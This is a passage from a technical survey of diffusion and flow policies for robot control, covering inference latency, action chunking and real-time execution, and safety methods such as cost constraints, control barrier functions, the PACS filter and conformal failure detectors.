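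Chunks keep the robot moving, but they do not make it quick to react. *FlashVLA* (2026), a method for speeding up large robot models, estimates the average reaction time as the inference time plus half the time the robot spends executing each chunk. The half appears because an unexpected event can happen at any point between two observations. The example gives these reaction times:

| Denoising steps | Actions executed per chunk | Average reaction | Slowest reaction |
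|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 260 ms | 420 ms |
| 1 | 16 | 170 ms | 330 ms |
| 10 | 5 | 150 ms | 200 ms |
| 1 | 5 | 60 ms | 110 ms |

Executing five actions instead of 16 helps slightly more than replacing ten passes with one. However, executing fewer actions creates more joins between chunks, and the policy may switch from one mode to another at each join.

### Policies with small networks

Gao and colleagues timed the off-policy methods in FLOWRL on the HalfCheetah task, using one NVIDIA L40S GPU. The networks are small because the task's state is a short list of numbers.

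| Method | Actions per second | Gradient steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic (Gaussian) | 2,623 | 1,242 |
| QVPO | 1,397 | 151 |
| DPMD | 1,313 | 126 |
| QSM | 1,286 | 676 |
| SDAC | 1,220 | 256 |
| DACER | 728 | 603 |
| QVPO, original PyTorch code | 92 | 75 |

DACER, the slowest method implemented in FLOWRL, takes 1.4 ms per action, well within a 20 ms control period. The diffusion methods are only 1.9 to 3.6 times slower than Soft Actor-Critic at producing an action, probably because starting any GPU computation takes a fixed time, and a few more passes through a small network add little to it. The implementation makes a larger difference. FLOWRL compiles the whole denoising loop into one program with JAX, and its version of QVPO produces actions 15 times as fast as the original code.

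Training speeds vary more. Every method runs the denoising chain in its critic updates, but SDAC, DPMD and QVPO, which weight examples by value, also generate many actions per state. At these speeds, a million gradient steps would take 13 minutes with Soft Actor-Critic, 25 minutes with QSM and 2.2 hours with DPMD. Slower training takes more computer time but does not affect the quality of control, since a simulator waits for the policy. Choi and colleagues add that running many simulated environments in parallel speeds up data collection, which offsets some of the sampling time.

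### Fewer denoising steps

Camera images require larger networks, and the delay becomes serious. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step Diffusion Policy*, timed a Diffusion Policy of Chi et al.'s design on an NVIDIA V100 GPU. Reading the images took 9 ms, and each denoising pass took about 7 ms. They also measured performance on Push-T and five Robomimic datasets, using five training runs:

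| Sampler | Passes | Denoising time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with fresh noise | 100 | 660 ms | 82.9% |
| Deterministic (DDIM) | 10 | 66 ms | 83.6% |
| Deterministic (DDIM) | 1 | about 7 ms | 0% |
| Distilled network | 1 | 7 ms | 84.3% |

Cutting the number of denoising steps from 100 to ten did not reduce average performance and required no retraining, but a single step failed on every task. Pan and colleagues' regression and two-pass policies showed that one or two passes can be enough if the network is trained for them.

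Wang and colleagues emphasise a speed-up from 1.5 to 62 decisions a second, a factor of 42, but this compares the distilled network with the 100-step sampler. Their physical robot used the ten-step sampler as its baseline. Compared with that, the distilled network cuts the time per decision, including image processing, from 75 to 16 ms, a factor of 4.7.

### One pass by distillation

One-Step Diffusion Policy (OneDP) distils a trained diffusion policy into a generator that needs only one network pass. The generator starts as a copy of that policy and learns to turn noise and camera images into an action chunk.

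Training adds noise to the generated action chunk and computes two scores for the noisy chunk. The frozen diffusion policy's score points towards chunks the original policy would produce. An auxiliary diffusion network keeps training on the generator's output, so its score points towards chunks the generator already produces. The generator's update follows the difference between the two scores, which is zero when the generator and the original policy produce the same distribution of chunks. In simulation, distillation took 20 passes through the data, compared with 1,000 for training the original policy.

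This procedure minimises KL(generator‖original policy), which barely penalises the generator for dropping a mode. Dropping modes did not hurt performance in these tests. A variant that takes no noise as input, and so produces exactly one action chunk per observation, still averaged 82.6%. Best-of-N sampling would not help that variant, because all its samples are identical.

On a physical arm, OneDP succeeded at least as often as the ten-step policy on all four tasks. When a person moved a milk box as the gripper reached for it, OneDP grasped the box and put it away in 10 of 10 attempts, and the ten-step policy did so in 8 of 10. On a coffee machine task, OneDP succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts and the ten-step policy in 16. These differences in success rate are small and could be due to chance. Completion times are better evidence, because the average fell from 36 to 26 seconds in the attempts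 where every policy succeeded. The robot took commands at only 20 Hz for stability, so it could not use OneDP's full 62 decisions a second.

The earlier Consistency Policy trains a network to give the same final action from any point on a denoising path. In the OneDP team's own comparison, it averaged 67% with one pass and 71% with three, while OneDP averaged 83%. *One-Step Flow Policy* (2026) attributes the weakness of consistency distillation to averaging between modes. Its method combines consistency training with a score comparison like OneDP's, and trains from scratch instead of copying a finished policy.

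In offline reinforcement learning, Flow Q-Learning and Nguyen's MeanFlow version of it also generate an action in one forward pass. To keep the modes of the action distribution separate, the single network in any such policy has to change its output steeply between noise samples that lead to different modes.

### Reusing the previous chunk

Consecutive chunks overlap, so a policy can reuse unfinished work instead of starting every chunk from pure noise. Streaming Diffusion Policy, a 2024 method, keeps a buffer of future actions in which the next action is clean and later ones are increasingly noisy. Each pass removes some noise from every action in the buffer. The robot executes the actions at the front as they become clean, and the policy adds new noise at the end. This takes very few passes per control period. However, most of the passes on each action use older observations, and only the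 last ones use the newest.

*FlashVLA* applies streaming to π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. With two cameras, the time per decision fell from 45.8 to 26.7 ms on an RTX 4090 and from 37.0 to 20.3 ms on the newer RTX 5090, which allows about 50 updates a second. These figures exclude the time to fill the buffer at the start of a task.

A policy can also start generation from actions it has already executed, as in *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models*. Using a single step, this method reduced the latency of three large robot models on an A100 GPU.

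### Real-time chunking

If the robot stops while the policy computes, it moves in bursts. In the example, a robot that executes 320 ms of movement and then waits 100 ms stands still 24% of the time. The pauses also change how the robot and the objects move, which creates situations unlike those in the policy's training data.

The alternative is to compute the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. This removes the pauses, but the new chunk may not continue smoothly from the old one. Suppose the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle, and the policy uses a later observation to generate a chunk that goes under it. By the time the new chunk is ready, the arm is already rising. Switching chunks would jerk the arm violently, and averaging them would steer it towards the obstacle.

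Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solve this with real-time chunking, which requires no retraining. If computing a chunk takes d control periods, the robot will certainly execute the next d actions of the old chunk. The method holds these fixed and generates the rest to fit them, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a picture. At each denoising step, it adds a correction to the flow's velocity:

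v_θ + min(β, g_t) · [W(Y − â)]ᵀ ∂â/∂x_t, with g_t = (t² + (1 − t)²) / (t(1 − t))

Here Y is the remainder of the old chunk, â is the predicted clean chunk, and W weights each action. The correction pushes the prediction towards the old chunk wherever W is large. This resembles value guidance at the predicted clean action, with the distance from the old chunk in place of the critic. The factor g_t is infinite at t = 0, so β limits it to 5. Without the limit, chunks diverged when the policy used only a few denoising steps.

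In the robot experiments, a chunk has 50 actions at 50 Hz, the robot executes at least 25 before switching, and the delay is about six periods. The first six actions have weight 1. The weight then falls from 0.88 for the seventh action to 0.19 for the sixteenth and almost zero for the twenty-fifth, and the last 25 actions are unconstrained. The gradual decline keeps the new chunk consistent with the old chunk's strategy while allowing it to respond to new observations. In simulation, fixing only the first d actions worked less well than the gradual decline, especially when d was small.

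Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on six two-armed tasks with π0.5, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. They ran 480 attempts, some with an extra 100 or 200 ms of delay. Real-time chunking completed tasks at the same rate regardless of the added delay, while the rate of a robot that paused between chunks fell steadily. With added delay, averaging overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate strongly enough to trigger the protective stop. Real-time chunking was also ahead without added delay, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. It kept its advantage after the researchers subtracted the pauses from the pausing robot's time, so it also made fewer mistakes.

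The correction requires a backward pass at every denoising step. On an RTX 4090, this pass raised the model's time for five steps from 76 to 97 ms. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) removes the overhead by simulating delays during training, so the network learns to continue from a fixed set of initial actions. On physical robots, it matched the original method in success and speed, and in simulation it did better at long delays. However, the designer must guess the likely delays before training, and the network can condition only on the fixed actions, not on the weighted ones after them. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) restores the weighted actions, also through training. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also moves the adaptation into training and reports better results than existing execution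 strategies.

These methods keep the robot moving during inference but don't let it react to new observations any sooner. They work only if the old chunk of actions lasts until the new one arrives. In real-time chunking, the delay can be at most half a chunk, which is 500 ms for a chunk of 50 actions at 50 Hz.

### Large robot models

In a vision-language-action model, a large backbone reads the images and the instruction once per decision, and a smaller action network runs at every denoising step. Reducing the number of steps therefore speeds up only part of the computation. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), a November 2026 paper, gives times for a model that generates 30 actions at once on an RTX 3090:

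| Part | 10 steps | 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone, once per decision | 85 ms | 85 ms |
| Action network, all steps | 163 ms | 32 ms |
| Whole computation, compiled | 283 ms | 148 ms |
| Whole computation, not compiled | 515 ms | 211 ms |

Cutting the denoising steps from ten to two makes the compiled model 1.9 times as fast. Compiling the ten-step model gives almost the same speedup and changes the predicted positions by at most 0.002 cm. *Reducing Temporal Redundancy for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Inference* (2026) replaces a ten-step solver with a two-step one and reuses visual features from earlier frames, since successive camera images are nearly the same.

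On a computer small enough to mount on the robot, the backbone alone can be too slow. *AdaVLA* (2026) timed π0.5 on a Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA board for robots. The backbone took 387 ms and ten flow steps took 558 ms, nearly a second in all. That exceeds the 500 ms delay that real-time chunking could compensate for with a 50-action chunk. Using a single step would cut the total to roughly 450 ms, just within that limit. *AdaVLA* varies the number of steps with how sharply the flow's path curves, but the backbone must still run whatever sampler is used.

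Drawing several samples from these models adds relatively little latency, because the samples can share one backbone pass. Black and colleagues measured 115 ms for a method that draws 16 chunks from π0.5 and chooses among them, compared with 76 ms for a single chunk. Best-of-N sampling with a large model may therefore increase latency by about half rather than N-fold, as long as the critic is small.

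### What a latency figure includes

Published times for the same model vary widely, so a claimed speed-up is hard to interpret without its baseline. On an RTX 4090, π0.5 takes 46 ms in *FlashVLA*'s optimised baseline and 76 ms in Black and colleagues' tests. *Faster and Better?* (2026), a critique of benchmarks for accelerated robot models, reports 314 ms without compilation. The fastest acceleration method in that test cut the time by a factor of 2.6, to 123 ms, which is still slower than the other two results without such a method. The tests differ in cameras, chunk length and possibly the number of denoising steps, but compilation probably accounts for much of the gap.

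Reported inference times for Chi et al.'s Diffusion Policy vary widely. *Body Schema Policy* (2026) reports 394 ms for Diffusion Policy on an RTX 6000 Ada, and 13.9 ms for its own diffusion policy, which stores the visual features and replays a precompiled program for each denoising pass. *RTPolicy* (2026) runs Diffusion Policy with a ten-step sampler and reports about 11 ms on an RTX 4090, about the same as its own method. Fast inference does not guarantee fast reactions. For example, the robot in *Body Schema Policy* executes all 16 actions in a chunk before it uses another observation.

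Some latency figures cover only the GPU's work. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 32 decisions a second on an RTX 4090, timed from when the images are on the GPU to when the action chunk is ready there. This excludes preparing and transferring the input and communicating with the robot. On Black and colleagues' mobile robot, such steps added 42 ms to the model's 97 ms.

### Whole-body control at 50 Hz

A humanoid robot's controller must correct the joints 50 times a second to keep the robot balanced, which leaves little room for delay. *OneSteer* (October 2026) does this with a diffusion model that needs one pass. The model takes the robot's joint readings and a reference motion and generates a 0.96-second plan of states and actions. A second, small network turns the first few planned states into a joint command, and the process repeats every control period. Because the model generates states, it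 is closer to a diffusion planner than to a diffusion policy, but it has to meet the same deadline.

One pass, including the second network, takes 3.8 ms on an RTX 4090. The physical robot, a Unitree G1, uses two passes, which take 4.2 ms on its onboard Jetson Orin NX when the computations run back to back. In normal operation, with one computation every 20 ms and less optimised code, they took 13.1 ms, or 15.5 ms with input and output, leaving 4.5 ms to spare. The robot completed all 27 trials of nine motions without falling.

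A flow version of the same model tracked motions as well as the one-pass model, but no better, with two steps (5.3 ms on the RTX 4090) and with four (8.3 ms). Several denoising steps can therefore fit into a 20 ms period if the network is small and has no images to process. The one-pass model turns almost every starting noise into the same plan, so it gives up multimodality, but this matters little for a controller whose reference motion already specifies what to do.

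A slower diffusion policy can instead leave balance to a separate fast controller. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) runs a diffusion policy at 10 Hz, with chunks of 12 actions, above a 50 Hz controller. *Humanoid SRL* (2026) uses 50 denoising steps to generate target positions at 50 Hz. It blends successive chunks over ten steps, and learned controllers follow the targets at 200 Hz. This way, the policy's delay affects how soon the robot changes its plan, but not whether it stays upright.

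Latency is now mostly solved for slow manipulation with position control, because the arm can hold still or finish its old chunk of actions while the policy computes the next one. It still matters when the robot cannot safely wait, as in catching a thrown object or controlling forces directly. Cheap onboard hardware also remains a constraint. *RTPolicy* needs 11 ms on a desktop RTX 4090 but reaches only 7 decisions a second on a 25-watt Jetson Orin NX. *OneSteer*, which does not use camera input, meets its 20 ms deadline on the same type of board.

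## Reliability and safety in control

A policy that meets its deadline can still choose a dangerous action. Average success is a weak guide to this danger, because a robot that fails once in fifty attempts scores almost as well as one that never fails, yet it fails far too often to work safely near people. Researchers have added protections to the training of diffusion policies, to the denoising, and to the controllers that execute the actions, but all of these protections rest on assumptions about the robot or its surroundings.

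### How diffusion policies go wrong

Some samples land between two modes. In the earlier example, a denoiser of limited steepness left at least 4% of its actions in this gap. The harm depends on which actions lie there. Datres and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, where two very different sets of joint angles can put the hand in the same place, but angles halfway between them put it somewhere else. Even if a steeper denoiser cuts the share to 0.4%, a robot that draws 100 actions in states with two modes has about a one-in-three chance of executing at least one action from the gap.

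The policy can also pick different modes on successive decisions. Suppose it generates four chunks before the robot has clearly passed to one side of an obstacle, and each side is equally likely every time. The robot will switch sides at least once in seven out of eight attempts. Averaging overlapping chunks doesn't solve this, because the averaged path can lead into the obstacle.

A critic adds its own errors, because best-of-N sampling and value guidance both favour actions whose value the critic overestimates. The risk grows when a second critic estimates future harm, because an action that earns a high reward by being reckless gets a high score whenever the second critic underestimates that harm.

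When a policy acts on camera images, a moved camera, a shadow or a new tablecloth changes the features that the image network extracts. The denoiser receives the same distorted features on every pass, so more denoising steps cannot correct them. The resulting action still looks clean and gives no sign that the input was unusual.

### Unseen terrain and other robots

A policy can also meet surroundings that its training did not include. Choi and colleagues trained policies with eight methods for the four-legged Unitree Go2, which sensed the ground with a laser scanner, on simulated random bumps, stairs, slopes and boxes. They then ran the policies, without further training, on three new kinds of ground and on two other four-legged robots. The table gives the average number of steps before a fall.

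| Test | GenPO | PPO | Six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, training ground | 961 | 874 | 547–644 |
| Go2, waves | 869 | 424 | 59–89 |
| Go2, obstacles | 568 | 790 | 671–731 |
| Go2, stepping stones | 494 | 859 | 474–651 |
| Unitree A1 | 863 | 470 | 531–584 |
| Boston Dynamics Spot | 58 | 5 | 89–99 |

GenPO lasted twice as long as PPO on wavy terrain and nearly twice as long on the A1, a similar robot from the same maker. Among obstacles it fell sooner than all seven other methods, and on stepping stones PPO lasted 1.7 times as long. GenPO followed its speed commands more closely than PPO in every test, even those where it fell early. Choi and colleagues saw it pass too close to obstacles and follow commands onto dangerous ground, which they attribute to overfitting to the reward on the training terrain. The results fit this explanation, because crossing wavy terrain mostly takes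 balance, while obstacles and gaps sometimes require the robot to depart from its command.

A long survival time can also make a policy look better than it is. The six other methods outlasted GenPO on the Spot, but their error in following speed commands was about 1.5 to 1.7 in every test, including on the training robot, where GenPO's error was 0.5. They never walked as instructed, so they may have met fewer hazards. Three of the six (DIPO, QVPO and DACER) use diffusion policies, and they survived about as long as the other three. In these tests, the training method affected robustness more than the type of policy did.

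### Limits on average cost

Choi and colleagues conclude that online diffusion methods need explicit safety constraints. The usual constraint uses a second signal, the cost c, which might be 1 whenever the robot touches something it should not. Training then maximises the expected return subject to

E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

where d is the cost budget. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, call this a soft constraint, because it holds only on average and allows violations whenever d is positive.

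Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the attempt, and the cost limit d is 0.01. A policy that collides immediately in one attempt out of a hundred meets the constraint exactly. Discounting weakens the constraint further. With γ = 0.99, a collision after 500 steps counts as only 0.0066, so a policy that collides at step 500 in every attempt also satisfies the constraint.

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, apply an average-cost constraint to a diffusion policy that learns online. They start from the Lagrangian, a standard device that turns a constraint into a price. Let Q_c be a critic for the cost and m the price per unit of cost. The target policy is

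π(a|s) ∝ exp( [ Q(s,a) − m(Q_c(s,a) − d) ] / λ )

The algorithm raises m while the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. For a fixed m, the target is the maximum-entropy target with m times the cost subtracted from Q. A denoiser can learn this target from the critics' gradients at candidate clean actions, as in iDEM.

Training with this target was unstable. The price starts low and the cost critic is inaccurate at first, so denoising leads to actions with high reward and high cost. The price then rises, which changes the target, and the denoiser has to adapt while the cost critic is still learning. Cheng and colleagues' method, ALGD, uses an augmented Lagrangian, which makes the price depend on the action:

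price = max( 0, m + ρ(Q_c(s,a) − d) )

This penalty weight multiplies the gradient of Q_c in the denoiser's target, and ρ sets how fast the weight rises as the expected cost exceeds the budget. With m = 0.1, ρ = 1 and a budget of 10, an action with an expected cost of 25 gets a weight of 0.1 + 1 × (25 − 10) = 15.1, instead of the 0.1 it would get from m alone. The penalty is therefore strong even before m has grown.

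The ALGD paper states that this change leaves the optimal policy the same. But by its formula, the old and new objectives differ by (ρ/2)(Q_c − d)² wherever the multiplier is positive. The two are equal for actions exactly on the budget (Q_c = d), but at a positive temperature the probabilities of other actions change.

ALGD met the cost budget on every simulated task, both in the Safety-Gym benchmark and in MuJoCo with speed limits. On some tasks, Gaussian baselines earned high rewards by exceeding the budget. A baseline that restricted the policy to an estimated safe set had low costs but also low rewards. ALGD still constrains only the average cost, and because it learns by acting, the robot has to incur costs before the critic can predict them. Cheng and colleagues do not prove that training converges with finite data, and they tested ALGD only in simulation.

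### Learning which states are still safe

Setting the cost budget to zero does not give a workable per-step guarantee. Zheng and colleagues point out that expected cost is never negative and a learned estimate of it is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every state would count as unsafe. The constraint also has no solution in some states, because no policy can avoid a violation there.

The offline method FISOR first learns from which states the robot can still stay safe. A function h(s) is positive when the robot is inside a forbidden region and negative when it is outside. V_h(s) is the largest value of h that the robot will meet from s onwards if it acts as safely as possible. When V_h(s) ≤ 0, some policy can keep the robot safe from s onwards, and s is called feasible.

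A car travelling at 30 m/s on a single-lane road, 20 metres before a closed section, has not yet violated the constraint, and h is −20. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 56 metres to stop, so it stops 36 metres inside the section. V_h is therefore 36, and the state is infeasible.

FISOR learns this quantity from recorded data with a modified Bellman update:

Q_h(s,a) ← (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max( h(s), V_h(s′) )

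The update takes a maximum instead of the usual sum, so a long safe stretch cannot offset one violation. It gives the true worst case only in the limit as γ approaches 1. An asymmetric squared error, like IDQL's but with the weighting reversed, moves V_h towards the lowest Q_h among the recorded actions, so the algorithm never evaluates unrecorded actions.

The goal then depends on whether the state is feasible. In feasible states, the policy maximises reward using only actions with Q_h ≤ 0. In infeasible states, it minimises the coming violation regardless of reward. In both cases, it must stay close to the behaviour policy ν. The solution again has the form π* ∝ ν·w, so the policy can train on the weighted denoising loss from the section on regression. In feasible states, w is exp(A/λ) for safe actions, where A is the reward advantage, and zero for unsafe ones.

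Suppose the data for a feasible state hold three equally common actions:

| Action | Reward advantage | Q_h | Share with reward weights only, λ = 0.1 | Share under FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the corner | 0.3 | +0.2 | 87% | 0 |
| Take the normal line | 0.1 | −0.1 | 12% | 88% |
| Slow down | −0.1 | −0.5 | 2% | 12% |

FISOR learns feasibility, reward and policy in separate processes, so errors in one do not keep feeding back into the others. On DSRL, a standard benchmark for safe offline learning, it was the only method compared that met the safety requirement on every task, and it had the highest return on most.

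The constraint covers every state in theory, but V_h comes from a network trained on limited data, and an error near the boundary can label a state as safe when a violation is already unavoidable. Giving an action zero weight also does not stop the policy from generating it. Suppose the recorded actions run evenly from −1 to 1, and those between −0.3 and 0.3 hit an obstacle. The weights remove the middle actions and leave two modes separated by a gap of 0.6. By the earlier formula, a noise-to-action function with a slope of at most 16 puts at least 1.5% of its samples in that unsafe gap.

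### Barrier functions during denoising

A constraint that applies at decision time can act on the sample itself. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, do this with control barrier functions, a tool from control theory. A barrier function b(x) is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in forbidden ones. SafeDiffuser is a planner, so its sample is a whole path. Each denoising step goes as follows:

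1. Run the ordinary step, which proposes a change u for every point x on the path.
2. Check whether ∇b(x)·u + α(b(x)) ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.
3. If the check fails, find the closest change that passes it, by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program.
4. Apply the change and go on to the next denoising step.

On the boundary, α(b) is zero, so a point may not move into the forbidden region. A point that starts inside that region, as many do when the path begins as noise, has to move out of it at a minimum rate. With α(b) = 0.5b, the violation shrinks by at least a factor of e^−0.5 per step, so a violation of 1 falls to about 0.00005 or less after 20 steps. The theorem guarantees safety with "almost probability 1", and its proof requires enough denoising steps for the violation to shrink to nearly zero.

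In simulated mazes, the unprotected planner's paths reached a barrier value of −0.98. Guidance with a safety gradient improved this only to −0.79 and cut the planner's score from 1.02 to 0.50. For an obstacle with a more complicated shape, guidance made the violation worse. The projection kept the violation below a millionth and scored between 0.76 and 0.81. All the scores varied widely between runs.

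The projection also raised the time per denoising step from 0.007 to 0.106 seconds, or 27 seconds for 256 steps. The designer must be able to write the constraint as a known, differentiable function, which is simple for a ceiling height but hard for a rule like "do not spill the coffee".

The guarantee covers each point on the path but not the movement between points. If the starting noise places one point to the left of an obstacle and the next to its right, the barrier keeps each point on its own side. The finished path then goes through the obstacle between them, a fault known as a local trap. Xiao and colleagues reduce the problem by relaxing the constraint early in denoising and tightening it towards the end.

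A larger weakness is that a robot may not be able to follow a safe plan. Jang, Ancha and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a limit on the height of its body:

| Method | Score | Violation rate in execution | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no constraint | 71 | not reported | 394 ms |
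| Diffuser with safety guidance | 17 | 80% | 592 ms |
| SafeDiffuser | 17 | 85% | 1,012 ms |
| SafeStreamingFlow, filter off | 57 | not reported | 7.5 ms |
| SafeStreamingFlow | 51 | 0% | 7.3 ms |

Every plan from SafeDiffuser satisfied the limit. But the projection changes states without accounting for the forces needed to produce them, so the real movement departs from the plan. SafeFlowMatcher, an earlier planner by some of the same researchers, had a violation rate of 99%.

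SafeStreamingFlow matches each generation step to one step of physical time. The network predicts the next state, a simple controller converts it into a command, and a barrier condition adjusts that command. The robot's measured state can feed into the next prediction.

The condition has to cover two steps, because a command changes the speed first and the position only afterwards. Suppose a robot is 1 metre from a wall and moving towards it at 1.5 m/s, with a new command every 0.1 seconds. The barrier is the distance to the wall, and α limits how much it can shrink to 20% per step. The distance after one step is already fixed at 0.85 metres, which is 0.05 above the permitted minimum of 0.80. The second condition lets this margin shrink by at most 20%, to 0.04. The distance after two steps must then be at least 0.72 metres, so the command has to cut the speed to 1.3 m/s or less, which takes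 a deceleration of at least 2 m/s². If the robot can manage only 1 m/s², no command satisfies the condition.

The theorem assumes that a suitable command exists at every step, which Jang and colleagues do not prove for their barriers. On the largest maze, the filter occasionally found no solution, and a few runs broke the constraint. In a simulated car race on the Budapest track, the filter cut the violation rate from 97% to 20%. SafeDiffuser never completed that track.

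In a simulated warehouse, SafeStreamingFlow reached its goal in 51% of runs and had one violation in 100 runs, while SafeDiffuser reached it in 34% and had 19 violations. The classical planner RRT*, which searches a known map, reached it in 56% and had no violations. These results are a strong reason to use RRT* where a good map exists.

Another approach uses a model of the robot during denoising. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) guide each denoising step with barrier functions. Before the next step, a model predictive controller, which optimises a short plan under the robot's dynamics, refines the trajectory. They report better safety and task success than earlier methods in four simulated scenarios with a Franka arm, three of them with moving obstacles. They also ran the method on the physical arm.

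### Filters on the finished action

A filter can instead leave the denoising unchanged and correct the commands as the robot moves. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues found that this can severely degrade a diffusion policy's performance.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) explains how a barrier-function filter can degrade a policy's performance. The filter changes each command as little as possible, but the small changes add up to a different path. The training demonstrations did not use such a filter, so the new path leads to states that the data do not contain, and the policy handles them badly.

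Römer and colleagues compared two safety filters on a physical Franka arm that put red blocks into a box while a person took away the green ones. The arm succeeded in 43% of 30 attempts with a barrier-function filter and in 80% with their own filter, PACS, which slows the arm without moving it off its path. In simulation, on three Robomimic tasks with an added moving object, the barrier filter averaged 4% success and PACS about 70%.

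PACS works in four steps:

1. Convert the action chunk into a smooth trajectory through the same positions, within the arm's limits on speed and acceleration.
2. Up to 1,000 times a second, compute the space the arm could occupy if it followed the next piece of that trajectory and then braked to a halt along the same path. Compute the space that each nearby person or object could reach in the same time.
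3. If the two spaces do not overlap, execute the next piece. Tasks that involve touching a person also allow an overlap if the arm would by then be moving too slowly to hurt anyone.
4. Otherwise, execute the braking motion that passed the check on the previous round.

The guarantee follows by induction. If the arm starts in a safe state, it always has a braking motion that has already passed the check. The proof assumes limits on how fast people and objects can move, on the errors and delay of the sensors, and on how far the arm strays from its trajectory. It requires no assumptions about the policy, so it holds for any diffusion policy, even if it samples unusual actions. The checks also continue while the arm executes a chunk, when the policy does not use new observations.

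The policies received camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so a slow or halted arm gives inputs like those in the training data. The table shows the results on hardware, with 30 attempts per row and setting.

| Task | Success, no filter | Success, PACS | Time in an unsafe state, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking a block from a hand | 100% | 97% | 32% |
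| Taking a block from a hand, SmolVLA model | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Putting a fork into a mouth | 63% | 63% | 85% |

With PACS, the arm was never in an unsafe state. Without it, every attempt included at least one unsafe state, and the arm was in one 56% of the time on average. A state counts as unsafe if it fails the worst-case check, even if the arm hits nobody. The feeding task is the closest of these to medical care, but its measured attempts used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. A real person took part only in a demonstration.

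PACS protects people only from the hazards it checks for, such as a fast-moving arm. It would not stop the arm from offering the wrong food. It also works only where stopping is safe, which is true for an arm on a table but not for a two-legged robot in mid-stride or a car on a motorway. If a fixed obstacle blocked the path, the arm would brake in front of it and stay there. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such obstacles to future work.

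### Testing a policy that acts at random

Diffusion policies are difficult to verify directly because the same state can lead to different actions and no formula gives the probability of a bad one. PACS checks every movement as it happens, so the policy itself does not need to be verified.

The remaining option is to count failures. If n independent attempts produce none, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. SafeStreamingFlow had no failures in 100 Hopper runs, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. Showing that a rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At 33 seconds per attempt, the average time for block sorting with PACS, that is about 27 hours of robot time, and the test must be repeated whenever the policy or its surroundings change.

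A deterministic sampler with fixed starting noise removes the randomness from action generation, and it barely reduced success in Pan and colleagues' tests. It also lets an engineer reproduce any failure exactly. But there are still far too many states to test, and if the fixed noise leads to an action between modes in some state, the policy will repeat that action every time the robot reaches that state.

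### Failure detectors

For many camera-based tasks, nobody can write down the set of safe states. A failure detector offers weaker protection. It computes a score at every decision, such as how much several sampled chunks disagree, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. FAIL-Detect, a 2025 detector for policies that learn by imitation, needs no examples of failure and sets its threshold by conformal prediction. The simplest form of conformal prediction works like this:

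1. Run the policy until it has succeeded n times, and record the highest score in each successful attempt.
2. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, δ.
3. Sort the n scores from low to high and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold.

With n = 99 and δ = 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If the next successful attempt takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time, whatever the policy or the distribution of scores. The method uses the highest score of each attempt because, if each decision had its own 5% chance of a false alarm, almost every attempt with 200 decisions would trigger one.

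The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, which depend on how well the score separates good attempts from bad ones. Samples normally disagree at a fork in the route, so disagreement doesn't always signal a problem. A policy that has collapsed to one mode may also produce ten nearly identical wrong action chunks in an unfamiliar state, which keeps the score low. The rank argument behind the guarantee assumes that conditions stay the same, so if someone moves the camera, the guarantee no longer limits the false-alarm rate. The robot also needs a safe response to an alarm. An arm can usually stop, but a walking robot needs a recovery movement that works in the situation that set off the alarm.
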